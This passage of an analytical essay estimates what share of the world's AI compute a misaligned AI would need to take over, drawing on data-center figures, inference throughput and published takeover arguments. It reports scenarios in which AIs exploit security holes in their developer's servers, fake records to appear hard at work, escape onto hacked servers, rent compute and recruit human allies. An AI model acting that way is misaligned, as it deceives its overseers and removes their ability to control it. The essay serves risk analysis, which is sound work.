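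Epoch AI lists sites that are still under construction, according to its *Methodology*, but its percentages cover only running chips. Ben Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch analysis from June 2026, divides the 5.2 million H100e operating at the listed sites at the end of March by the 20.2 million that chip makers had sold by the end of December, which gives 26%. On the same basis, 27% in July would mean that about 7 million H100e were running and the other 5 million of the 12 million were still to be installed. Alternatively, all 12 million were running and the percentage was out of date. This is quite possible, because by September Epoch's list covered 44% of the world's compute, or roughly 14 million H100e.

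On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI put the figure at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. It was about 15% in November 2025, when Epoch's list had only 13 sites, all in the United States. Most of this rise probably comes from Epoch finding more sites rather than from compute moving into large data centers. The list also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many that use less than 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips could hold over 100,000 H100e, so three or four unlisted sites could together hold the reference share.

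The sizes of the largest sites are Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026. The shares below are of a world stock of about 50 million H100e, projected from the sales trend. China's Horinger site is included for comparison.

| Site | Owner of the chips | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 3.0% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 2.0% |
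| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1.6% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 1.5% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 1.5% |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 0.2% |

The top five sites together hold almost a tenth of the world's AI compute. Colossus 2 has nearly four times the reference share, and it grew more than fivefold in about 13 months. But the industry also grew quickly, so the largest sites' share of the world's compute hasn't risen much. Colossus 1, the largest site when it opened in 2024, had about 2.4% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year.

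Horinger is a Huawei data center that runs the company's own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will reach only 141,000 H100e by early 2028. It needs about two and a half times as much electricity per H100e as Colossus 2. A Chinese developer limited to Huawei's chips would need five sites like Horinger to reach the reference share.

The estimates for individual sites are rough. About 80% of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its figures sometimes change suddenly. In Epoch's *AI data centers updates*, the entry for Abilene doubled from 509,000 to 1,019,000 H100e within five days in the autumn of 2026. Half of the increase was new capacity, and half was a revision of the earlier estimate. On November 6, Epoch cut its estimate in the same log for Wuhu, a Huawei site, from 97,000 to 53,000.

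A large site often has more than one user. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought, as users. A system that controlled all of SpaceXAI's work there would therefore not control the whole site.

### One system on one developer's fleet

If a misaligned system would mainly use compute to run more copies of itself, the developer's total compute matters more than the amount at any single site, because separate copies can work in different places. The size of a site matters more for a large training run, because the chips constantly exchange results.

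At the end of 2025, 1% of the world's stock of AI compute was 200,000 H100e. The table below shows how much of each fleet an AI system would have had to divert to control that amount.

| Developer | Part of its fleet equal to 1% of the world stock |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 13% |
| Anthropic | 17% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 20% |
| SpaceXAI | 33% |

These fractions shrink when a developer grows faster than the industry. If OpenAI's compute triples or quadruples in 2026, 1% of the world stock will equal 8% to 10% of OpenAI's total at the end of the year.

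But no single model runs on the whole fleet. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, which left around 870,000 H100e for inference, divided among several models. A system that could reach only the inference chips would have had to divert 23% of them to get 1% of the world stock. Those chips were already busy serving about a billion users.

However, a model can also run on machines its developer doesn't control. If Epoch's high estimate is right, Microsoft used another 2% of the world stock to run OpenAI's models. Any misaligned goals in those models would have been present there too, and OpenAI could not have switched the machines off itself.

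An AI that had taken over OpenAI's entire fleet would have had only about 11% to 15% of the world's running compute. Most of the rest was busy with other work, so it could have protected people only if its owners had been able to switch it to defense in time.

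## How many AI workers a share of compute can run

The reference share of 400,000 H100e could probably run between a few hundred thousand and a few million copies of a leading AI model at once. With a smaller model or shorter tasks, it could run tens of millions. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 estimate and the one in the AI 2027 forecast fall in the same range when scaled to this number of chips, though they start from very different assumptions.

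### From chips to copies

Every estimate of this kind rests on one division:

copies running at once = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. A hundred tokens make about 75 words. In this formula, a copy is one stream of work with its own instructions and history. Hundreds of copies can share a single set of parameters in memory.

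The first term counts only the chips assigned to running the model, not those used for training or experiments. The second is the amount of text a chip produces each second across all its copies, which depends on the hardware, the model and the job. The third is partly a choice, because the same chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second, as the speed of human thought. Chatbot users start to find a model too slow below roughly 35 tokens a second. A copy running at 35 tokens a second produces text about four times as fast as a person thinks, and can do so around the clock.

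### Why memory matters more than processing speed

The chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token they write. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, which was then the most capable open model. Its parameters take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each, which fills the memory of about three of Nvidia's GB200 chips. A rack of 72 GB200s can move 576 terabytes a second, so it needs about 0.9 milliseconds to fetch all the parameters once, and about 0.9 seconds to write a thousand tokens. For a single user, the calculations would take less than a thousandth of that time, so the processors would spend nearly all of it waiting for memory.

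Batching makes use of the idle processors. The rack fetches the parameters once and uses them to write the next token for each of hundreds of copies. In Epoch's idealized model, going from 100 copies to 870 makes each answer take about 40% longer but raises the rack's total output sixfold. Beyond about 870 copies, the processors are fully used, and adding more copies only slows down the rest.

Those figures are for short tasks. A model also stores data in memory for every token it has processed or generated (its context), and it has to fetch this data, called the KV cache, for each new token. The longer a copy's context, the more memory and time it takes up. The computation for attention, which compares each token with earlier ones, grows even faster. In Epoch's first example, which has 8,000 tokens of input, the rack's processors are fully busy at 870 copies. With 25,000 tokens of input,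 they are fully busy at 130 copies.

A larger model has more parameters to fetch and usually needs more calculation for each token. Kimi K2.6 needs less calculation because it uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. But different tokens use different parameters, so a rack processing a large batch still has to fetch nearly all of them.

Raw processing speed still matters for reading input. A model can process all the tokens of its input in parallel, so the processors are the bottleneck and the memory is idle part of the time. Operators take advantage of this by having the chips read one user's input while writing another's answer.

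How much work a chip can do therefore depends on the job's mix of reading and writing, which varies a lot between AI agents. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the ratios of calculation to memory speed and to memory capacity differ substantially between chatbots, agents that operate a computer and other uses. Long sessions can also fill a chip's fast memory, and operators then have to move some of the notes to slower storage, as SemiAnalysis describes. No single number of tokens per H100e holds for all these jobs.

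### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, made his estimate in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems could be dangerous without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. Whoever trained the first human-level model would already have the hardware to run a huge number of copies.

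The calculation takes two figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the compute needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. Training takes 10^30 operations in total, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work, or about 300 million years

The compute that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year, a number equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population.

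Karnofsky assumes that the model arrives around 2036, from a single very large training run, and can do more or less any intellectual task that a person could do remotely from a computer. He adjusted both of Cotra's central figures, assuming that the model needs a tenth as much compute to run as she estimated and that its training run is about ten times larger than she expected anyone to be able to afford by then. His calculation also leaves out memory. It assumes that chips are as efficient at writing text as at training, whereas Epoch AI assumes that chips running OpenAI's models achieve only 5% to 30% of their peak speed.

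The training run is also about 2,000 times larger than the largest one known in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Performing Karnofsky's 10^30 operations in a year at 40% of peak speed would require about 40 million H100e, the entire world stock in mid-2026. The reference share is 1% of that stock, so it would run about 3 million of Karnofsky's copies.

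Current models need less compute to run than Karnofsky assumed. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At 35 tokens a second, that is 3.5 to 21 trillion operations a second, or 5 to 30 times less than his figure of 100 trillion. At that rate, the compute used in a training run the size of Grok 4's could run only about 1 to 5 million copies for a year.

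The estimate of several hundred million copies depends heavily on human-level AI needing a gigantic training run. If a much smaller run is enough, the developer starts with far fewer copies, though it can run more on its other chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects a number between these two. *Counting AGIs* quotes his prediction that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run "millions of instances of it", each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

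### A million fast copies in AI 2027

In the AI 2027 forecast, Dean starts from a developer's total compute instead of the compute used for a training run. He expects that by the end of 2027 the leading developer will have 15% to 20% of the world's compute and will use 6% of that share to run AI researchers. He estimates that this would be enough for about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

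6% × 15% = 0.9% of the world stock
6% × 20% = 1.2% of the world stock
1,000,000 copies × 50 = 50 million people thinking at human speed

About 1% of the world's compute would therefore do as much thinking as 50 million people who never slept. In the forecast, the world has 100 million H100e at that date, so 1% is a million H100e, or 2.5 times the reference share of 400,000. On the same assumptions, the reference share would run 400,000 copies and do as much thinking as 20 million such people.

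Dean's detailed table gives a lower figure than this headline. For the last quarter of 2027, it lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second, or 258 million tokens a second in total, while the headline implies about 670 million. At the forecast's human speed of 10 words a second, the table's total is equivalent to about 19 million people, or 8 million for the reference share.

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. Dean imagines a 2027 inference chip with the processing speed of 100 H100s and the memory speed of 200, and calculates two extremes for a thousand of these chips running a model of 10 trillion parameters. At one extreme, each chip holds the whole model and has enough memory left to run 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each, which gives 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. At the other, each group of ten chips shares one model and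 runs only ten copies, which gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times faster, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

A holder of compute would accept that loss only for work that has to be done step by step, such as a long proof or a response to an attack in progress. Dean expects developers to choose something in between.

The forecast also assumes that AI researchers will have improved AI itself by then. Its leading model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human's. Current hardware can already produce as much text as the forecast assumes, but the forecast level of ability is much more speculative.

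### The same sum with current models

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran Kimi K2.6. Buyers had about 3.4 million of these chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch's idealized model gave more than 600,000 tokens a second for a rack of GB200s on short tasks. Epoch then fitted the model to 111 real test runs. In the best fit, the chips ran at 65% of their specified calculating speed and 30% of their specified memory speed, with a small delay for each token, which lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second.

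Each of these chips equals about 2.5 H100e, so the reference share would be 160,000 chips, or 4.7% of the total. The table shows 4.7% of each of Epoch's three estimates, which all assume 1,000 output tokens per request.

| Input per request | All GB200s and GB300s, tokens per second | Reference share, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second | People thinking nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
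| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 940 million | 27 million | 110 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 280 million | 8 million | 33 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 24 million | 0.7 million | 3 million |

The same chips run 40 times as many copies on the shortest tasks as on the longest. The middle row is probably the closest to what agents do now. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays the work of real coding agents, whose requests averaged about 27,000 tokens of input. Epoch estimates that Google's services generate perhaps 130 million tokens a second. Even in the middle row, the reference share could generate about twice as many.

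Epoch's method probably understates how much agents could do with long contexts, because it assumes each request is processed from scratch. An agent's next request mostly repeats the previous one, so operators save a lot of computation by storing the results for the repeated part and reusing them. Artificial Analysis's test allows this and other shortcuts that companies use in practice.

But Kimi K2.6 was cheaper to run than the best models of its time. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5. Epoch guesses that about half of OpenAI's price was profit, while Kimi's developer charged little more than cost. If so, GPT-5.5 was almost four times as expensive to run, and the middle row shrinks to about 2 million copies and the other two to about 7 million and 180,000.

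We can check these figures against OpenAI's output. In 2025 the company used about 480,000 H100e to run its models, a little more than the reference share. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens they produced in two ways. It got 10 to 100 trillion a day from the chips' processing speed, and about 20 trillion from ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. Its combined estimate was 19 trillion a day, or 220 million a second. Per H100e, that is within about a third of the middle row's rate, though some of this agreement must be luck, since OpenAI's chips were older and its model was different.

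A newer estimate of the number of copies is lower. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from the supply of fast memory, which limits how many AI chips the industry can make. It converts projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027 into a number of GB300s and then into a number of agents. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones. If the world stock reaches about 130 million H100e by the end of 2027, as the current trend suggests, 400,000 H100e would run 100,000 to 530,000 of the frontier agents. The newest models are probably larger than GPT-5.5, and their agents work on longer tasks, so this lower range may be more accurate for the best systems.

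AI 2027's figures look realistic next to these, at least for total text output. Its headline figure requires about 670 tokens a second per H100e, and Kimi K2.6 already reaches about 700 in the middle row. But no current system reaches that total while running each copy at hundreds of tokens a second. Artificial Analysis measures how many agents a system can serve at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second each, and the number falls as the required speed rises.

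### How fast the number grows

The number of workers each H100e can run may be rising quickly. Li found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, which implies that the average H100e could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. The 4.6-fold rate comes from Li's own index, which Epoch calls the Inference Performance Index.

In May, Epoch had expected no such gain. It projected that the world's supply of tokens from a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold a year, the same rate it projected for processing speed. Memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so Epoch expected processors to become the bottleneck in the long run. The November figure is the better guide to the past year because Li calculated it from the chips sold in that period, but it is less useful for predicting whether the gains will last.

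Better software also increases the number of workers a given amount of compute can run. The price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Part of that comes from better chips, but much of it must come from smaller and more efficient models, since hardware hasn't improved nearly that fast. A group that kept the same 400,000 H100e for a year could therefore run several times as many workers of the same ability by the end. A misaligned system that was good at AI research could also look for such efficiency gains itself.

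### Why a copy is not an employee

A model usually needs more tokens than a person to do the same work. METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do, gave models software tasks and recorded how long the same tasks took people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, while a person thinks about 30,000 tokens in that time. A copy writing 35 tokens a second produces 126,000 tokens an hour, so it would do between an eighth and one and a quarter times as much work as a person. Two million copies would then do the work of 250,000 to 2.5 million people, or three times that many if the copies ran all day and the people worked eight hours.

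Epoch AI combined this conversion with the one based on thinking speed and estimated that OpenAI's 480,000 H100e could run 7 million "digital workers", each working an eight-hour day. The reference share would give about 6 million. The 90% range for OpenAI runs from 400,000 to 300 million, so the central figure is very uncertain. An older method, which divides a computer's speed by an estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000 workers for OpenAI's chips.

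All of these numbers apply only to tasks that the model can do at all. Where it can't, more copies don't help much.

Unreliability reduces the number further. An agent that gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes will finish a 100-step job only 37% of the time. Other copies can check its work, but they use chips too and may well miss the same errors. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully over six months. A misaligned system working in secret could not ask its developer for that help.

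Coordination sets another limit, especially in research. A second factory can double output by making the same goods as the first, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. To get more progress from more researchers, someone has to divide the problem, keep the pieces consistent and put the results together. Nobody has done this with millions of researchers. Identical copies of an AI have some advantages over people here, because they share the same training and one copy can pass on everything it has written down, but they also tend to have the same ideas.

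Research also needs experiments, and in AI research experiments need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' version of this objection with a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. If we give labor and compute equal weight, the formula is:

pace of progress = (½ × *C*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

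*C* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labor, both relative to today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits progress. With ρ at −0.2 and compute fixed, ten times as much labor speeds up progress 2.8-fold, and a thousand times as much speeds it up about 10-fold. Even unlimited labor couldn't speed it up more than about 30-fold, though that would still be an enormous acceleration. This cap depends on ρ, which economists normally estimate from ordinary industries, and nobody has observed research with labor this abundant.

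Dean applies the same constraint in AI 2027, where the leading developer spends 6% of its compute on running AI researchers and 35% on their experiments, because additional researchers would only have to wait for chips to run theirs. If a misaligned system divided the reference share in the same proportions, about 59,000 H100e would run copies and the rest would run experiments. That would reduce the GPT-5.5 estimate from 2 million copies to about 300,000. A system focused on earning money, writing software or persuading people would need far fewer experiments and could use most of its chips to run copies.

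Physical work is the hardest to convert. Karnofsky's copies can do only what a person could do from a computer, so they need robots or cooperative people to build or move anything. This doesn't settle whether such a workforce could overpower everyone else, but its speed would help it least with physical work. A model that thinks 50 times as fast as an engineer can design a machine sooner, but it still has to wait for the parts to arrive and the concrete to set.

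## The case that a small share would be enough

An absolute threshold is a fixed amount of compute that would be enough for a takeover, however much everyone else had. A threshold of 400,000 H100e would have been 1% of the world stock in mid-2026, but would be 0.4% a year later if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year. Each of the five largest developers used more than 400,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

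Nobody has measured what share of the world's AI compute a takeover would need. Several writers have given reasons to think the share is small, but their arguments support the claim that compute might not be the main obstacle better than they support any estimate of how much would be needed.

### Outnumbering people

Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still defeat us, and by "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. His argument on Cold Takes runs roughly as follows:

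1. Whoever builds the first human-level AI can run several hundred million copies of it.
2. The copies can earn money to rent more chips and can make their own software more efficient, so their number could grow into the billions.
3. The copies coordinate with each other against people.
4. People can't switch enough of them off in time.
5. So the AI population comes to rival humanity in numbers and resources, and can overpower it.

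The first premise involves a large share of compute. On Karnofsky's own assumptions, 300 million copies would take about the whole world stock of mid-2026. On Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers, 300 million would need about half the stock, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% of the stock to nine times all of it. The central estimate for the reference share is 6 million workers, which is more than the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces but far less than the world's population.

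The second premise is weaker than it first looks. At $1.95 an hour for an H100e, each of those digital workers would cost less than $1,200 a year to run, so one that could do a programmer's job would pay for itself many times over. But other people can rent chips and sell the same labor, and that competition would push wages down and chip rents up. A group of AIs could therefore outgrow the rest of the economy only if it was better than its competitors or well ahead of them. Chip production would also limit its growth.

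Karnofsky assumes the third premise for the sake of argument, supposing that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and work together, and leaves the reasons for later. His argument depends heavily on this assumption. He considers whether AIs owned by different companies and governments would keep each other in check, and answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs sided with each other. In that case the attackers have nearly all the world's AI compute, not a small share. If only the copies in one place are disloyal, people have other AIs to help them, and the argument depends much more on the first premise.

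Only the fourth premise concerns a small share of compute. Karnofsky grants that people could attack or shut down the few places where most servers are. He thinks the AIs would therefore need a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers and factories safely. Human allies could rent it for them, perhaps because they were paid or threatened. The AIs could also exploit security holes in their developer's servers and fake the records to appear hard at work for the company. A "relatively modest amount of property" could then house a huge population of AIs, which would recruit more allies, make money and develop weapons.

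He doesn't say how modest. By the estimate above, a headquarters with the reference share would have 6 million workers. Whether that is enough depends on what they could do before anyone stopped them. An enemy state with 6 million skilled workers would be dangerous, but it normally couldn't defeat everyone else.

Karnofsky thinks it could also be dangerous if people deliberately ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the available hardware. Carl Shulman, a researcher he quotes, compares the unused hardware to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could copy itself onto a few hacked servers, then earn money to rent more. In 2026, however, chips were too scarce for much hardware to lie idle.

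### A few copies of something much smarter

A takeover might not need many copies of an AI if each one was much more capable than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starting from the premise that human brains are nowhere near the limits of what is possible. According to the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get*, physics allows minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than ours, never sleep and can copy themselves.

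The second premise is that enough ability gives an AI power. Bostrom's list of cognitive superpowers includes hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning, and inventing weapons and better AI. An AI might not need all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that being strongly superior in one or two ways may be enough for a decisive advantage. If both premises are true, the number of copies of the AI hardly matters.

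One copy of an AI model needs very little hardware. Kimi K2.6 fits on about three GB200 chips, or 7.5 H100e. A model ten times as large would need about 75 H100e, which is 0.0002% of the mid-2026 stock. These figures are the minimum needed to hold the model in memory, and nobody claims that one copy of such a model could take over the world.

The book's own story uses far more. Its fictional AI, Sable, runs on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours, in a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that time it thinks more than a trillion vectors, the lists of numbers that are its units of thought. At one English word per vector, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all. If the GPUs were H100s, they would be about 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or 0.5% in mid-2026.

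That comes to only 20 million vectors a second. OpenAI's models produced about 220 million tokens a second in 2025, eleven times as many, and no takeover resulted. A vector may carry more meaning than a token, and Sable's thoughts all serve one purpose, while OpenAI's models were answering unrelated questions for about a billion users. Still, the comparison suggests that Sable is dangerous almost entirely because of how well it thinks, rather than how much compute it uses.

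Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that needing a whole civilization of AIs would delay a takeover much. Companies already run large fleets of agents in parallel, so If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* predicts that a million copies will be running soon after AIs become smart enough to win with that many. This seems right as far as compute goes. The reference share can probably run about 2 million copies of a model like GPT-5.5, and every large developer has a larger share. They add that an AI wouldn't have to build its own factories and supply chains at first, because it could use ours.

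The step from ability to power is the weaker one. *Superintelligence* and the 2025 book both rely on an AI being able to do things that no person has done, so there is no track record to check. Some of the work would also need slow physical experiments. A more capable system may also need a bigger model or more computation per problem, so even a few copies could use a lot of chips.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* goes further and argues that Yudkowsky's key assumptions, including those about how efficient brains are, are mostly wrong. If brains are already close to the limits of efficiency, an AI would have little or no room to improve itself quickly. But this objection applies mainly to an AI making itself vastly smarter within days on the hardware it already has, and less to one that became very capable through years of ordinary training at a large developer.

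### Human-level ability on a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks human-level AI will eventually need very little hardware. In early 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming computer of that time could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and Byrnes estimates that 10 to 100 trillion signals pass through them each second. If each signal is equivalent to about one arithmetic operation, the brain performs at most 100 trillion (10^14) operations a second. He also argues that the brain has learned less than 100 billion bits of information that can't be compressed, or about 12 gigabytes. A good gaming processor has enough speed and memory to match both figures.

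Other estimates are much higher. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 operations a second five years after its first demonstration. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed, the reference share could run about 3 million copies of a human-level AI at Byrnes's figure, but only about 1,000 at the Metaculus median.

Current models are evidence for Byrnes's view on this point. GPT-5 probably runs on a fifth of his limit or less. It can't do everything a person can, but it does many difficult things with less compute than the forecast would have made plausible.

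The memory requirement is less certain. One objection is that each synapse should count as a parameter, which gives a model of 100 trillion parameters, or 100 terabytes at one byte each. By the same calculation as for Kimi K2.6, this would fill about 600 GB200s, or 1,500 H100e. That is far more than a gaming computer can hold, but only 0.004% of the mid-2026 stock, and many copies could share the same parameters. So Byrnes could be wrong about memory by a factor of several thousand, and one human-level AI would still need only a tiny share of the world's compute.

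Byrnes's second claim is much more controversial. He believes that today's language models are the wrong kind of algorithm and that researchers will find a better one, closer to how the brain's cortex learns. He expects training with it to take a thousandth of the compute that training language models took in 2022. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take 30 person-years of research or less, and tens of thousands of groups could afford the hardware.

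His main evidence is the human brain, whose design evolution fitted into a fairly small genome. People with that same design learned to farm, write and build rockets. At 10^14 operations a second, thirty years of life come to about 10^23 operations, which the reference share could in principle perform in about four minutes. Karnofsky's training run uses ten million times as many operations. The two men agree on how much compute it takes to run a copy, but disagree almost completely on how much it takes to make one.

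The history of language models is evidence against the idea that better algorithms could make up for a small share of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the value of better algorithms has depended heavily on scale. Developers who kept increasing their compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller ones gained far less. The best innovations can also look modest in small experiments, so a group with few chips might not recognize them.

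*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this in which better algorithms stop helping once they have outrun the compute available:

*C* = *T* × min(*A*, *T*)

*C* is an AI system's capability, *T* is its training compute and *A* is the quality of its algorithms. In the usual model, *C* = *A* × *T*, so a system with a fixed number of chips could keep improving as long as it found better algorithms. In the extreme model, it would stop improving once *A* reached *T*. A misaligned system with a small share of compute would then need more chips to build a much better successor, however good its ideas were.

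DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, only partly supports this case. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable model from Meta took 30.8 million on faster chips. But DeepSeek-V3's most effective innovations work best at large scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

This evidence has a weakness, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also points out. Developers may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they were building at large scale, and nobody has put comparable effort into finding algorithms for small computers. Byrnes replies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the steady gains of language models come from features of those models, especially their dependence on data and compute, and so are weak evidence about an AI that works like a brain. That is fair, but it also means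 that no current trend supports his prediction. He acknowledges that people have tried for decades to work out the cortex's algorithm and failed.

There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that a given level of ability gets cheaper to reach. If a takeover needs a fixed level of ability, then:

share needed after *t* years = share needed now ÷ (*g* × *a*)^*t*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of the world stock and *a* is the factor by which the compute needed for that ability falls each year. The standard estimate of *a* for training is 3, based on models from 2012 to 2023. With that estimate and *g* at 2.5, a needed share of 1% would fall below 0.02% in two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that *a* was more like 16 to 60. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky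 founded.) The needed share would then fall from 1% to between 0.025% and 0.007% in one year.

These rates describe catching up with abilities a larger developer has already reached. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also predicts that models with small budgets will eventually catch up with the frontier, unless shared progress in algorithms stops altogether. Secret methods at the leading companies could greatly delay that.

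The evidence on scale, though, is about training. Once a developer has trained a dangerous system, it needs chips only to run, and evidence from current models supports this part of Byrnes's case.

### Small forces that beat empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, described three historical takeovers by small groups in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within about two years had taken the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

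Kokotajlo argues that a conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined. The conquistadors, he says, had better technology and more experience of conquest, but their advantage wasn't overwhelming, and they were often fighting each other at the same time. If a modest lead was enough for them, it might be enough for an AI with a small share of the world's resources.

The most common objection is that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Matthew Barnett makes this argument in a comment on the essay, citing the historians Jared Diamond, Alfred Crosby and Charles Mann. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor, his successor and most of the other leaders, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war. Europeans didn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and Barnett thinks this is because Africans were already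 immune to Old World diseases.

Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argued that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90%, the odds would have changed only tenfold. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, so he would still have been outnumbered a hundred to one. But a state that loses most of its people and its chain of command may lose much more than 90% of its ability to fight. Kokotajlo briefly conceded that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, and took this back after reading three long histories. He says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hasn't changed.

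The objection about allies seems more serious for the question of shares. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spaniards were between 0.2% and 0.6% of all the soldiers there, but their side had between a fifth and nearly three quarters of them. A small group led a large coalition to victory and later betrayed it, which is different from a small force defeating a much larger one.

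Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy was a large part of the explanation. He suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, one of them advised by AIs that end up in charge. The precedents therefore count against the idea that an AI must begin with more than half the world's power. They also suggest that it would have to gain much more power along the way, from people who had their own reasons to help it.

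We should also be careful about the conquistadors' supposed cunning. Much of the story comes from Spanish letters and memoirs, which Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, says recast the conquest as a just war and treated the local people as childlike. If the Spaniards' real advantage was technology that their enemies couldn't match, the precedent supports the argument from quality and adds little else. The conquest also wasn't always quick. Spain did not fully control Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

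### The limit in MIRI's proposed treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, drafted for MIRI, that would require governments to register and monitor every cluster of AI chips larger than 16 H100e. That is the smallest number in this debate with an exact legal definition. The limit applies to chips in one place and to chips in different places that work together over a network. Sixteen H100e is 0.00004% of the mid-2026 stock, and the reference share equals 25,000 clusters of that size.

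The limit follows from the treaty's training rules, which would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Sixteen H100s at half their peak speed reach 10^22 operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24, so an unregistered cluster would be too slow for a banned run. On the same assumptions, the reference share could reach 10^24 in about 42 minutes.

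There were also practical reasons for the limit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, though Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to 8.

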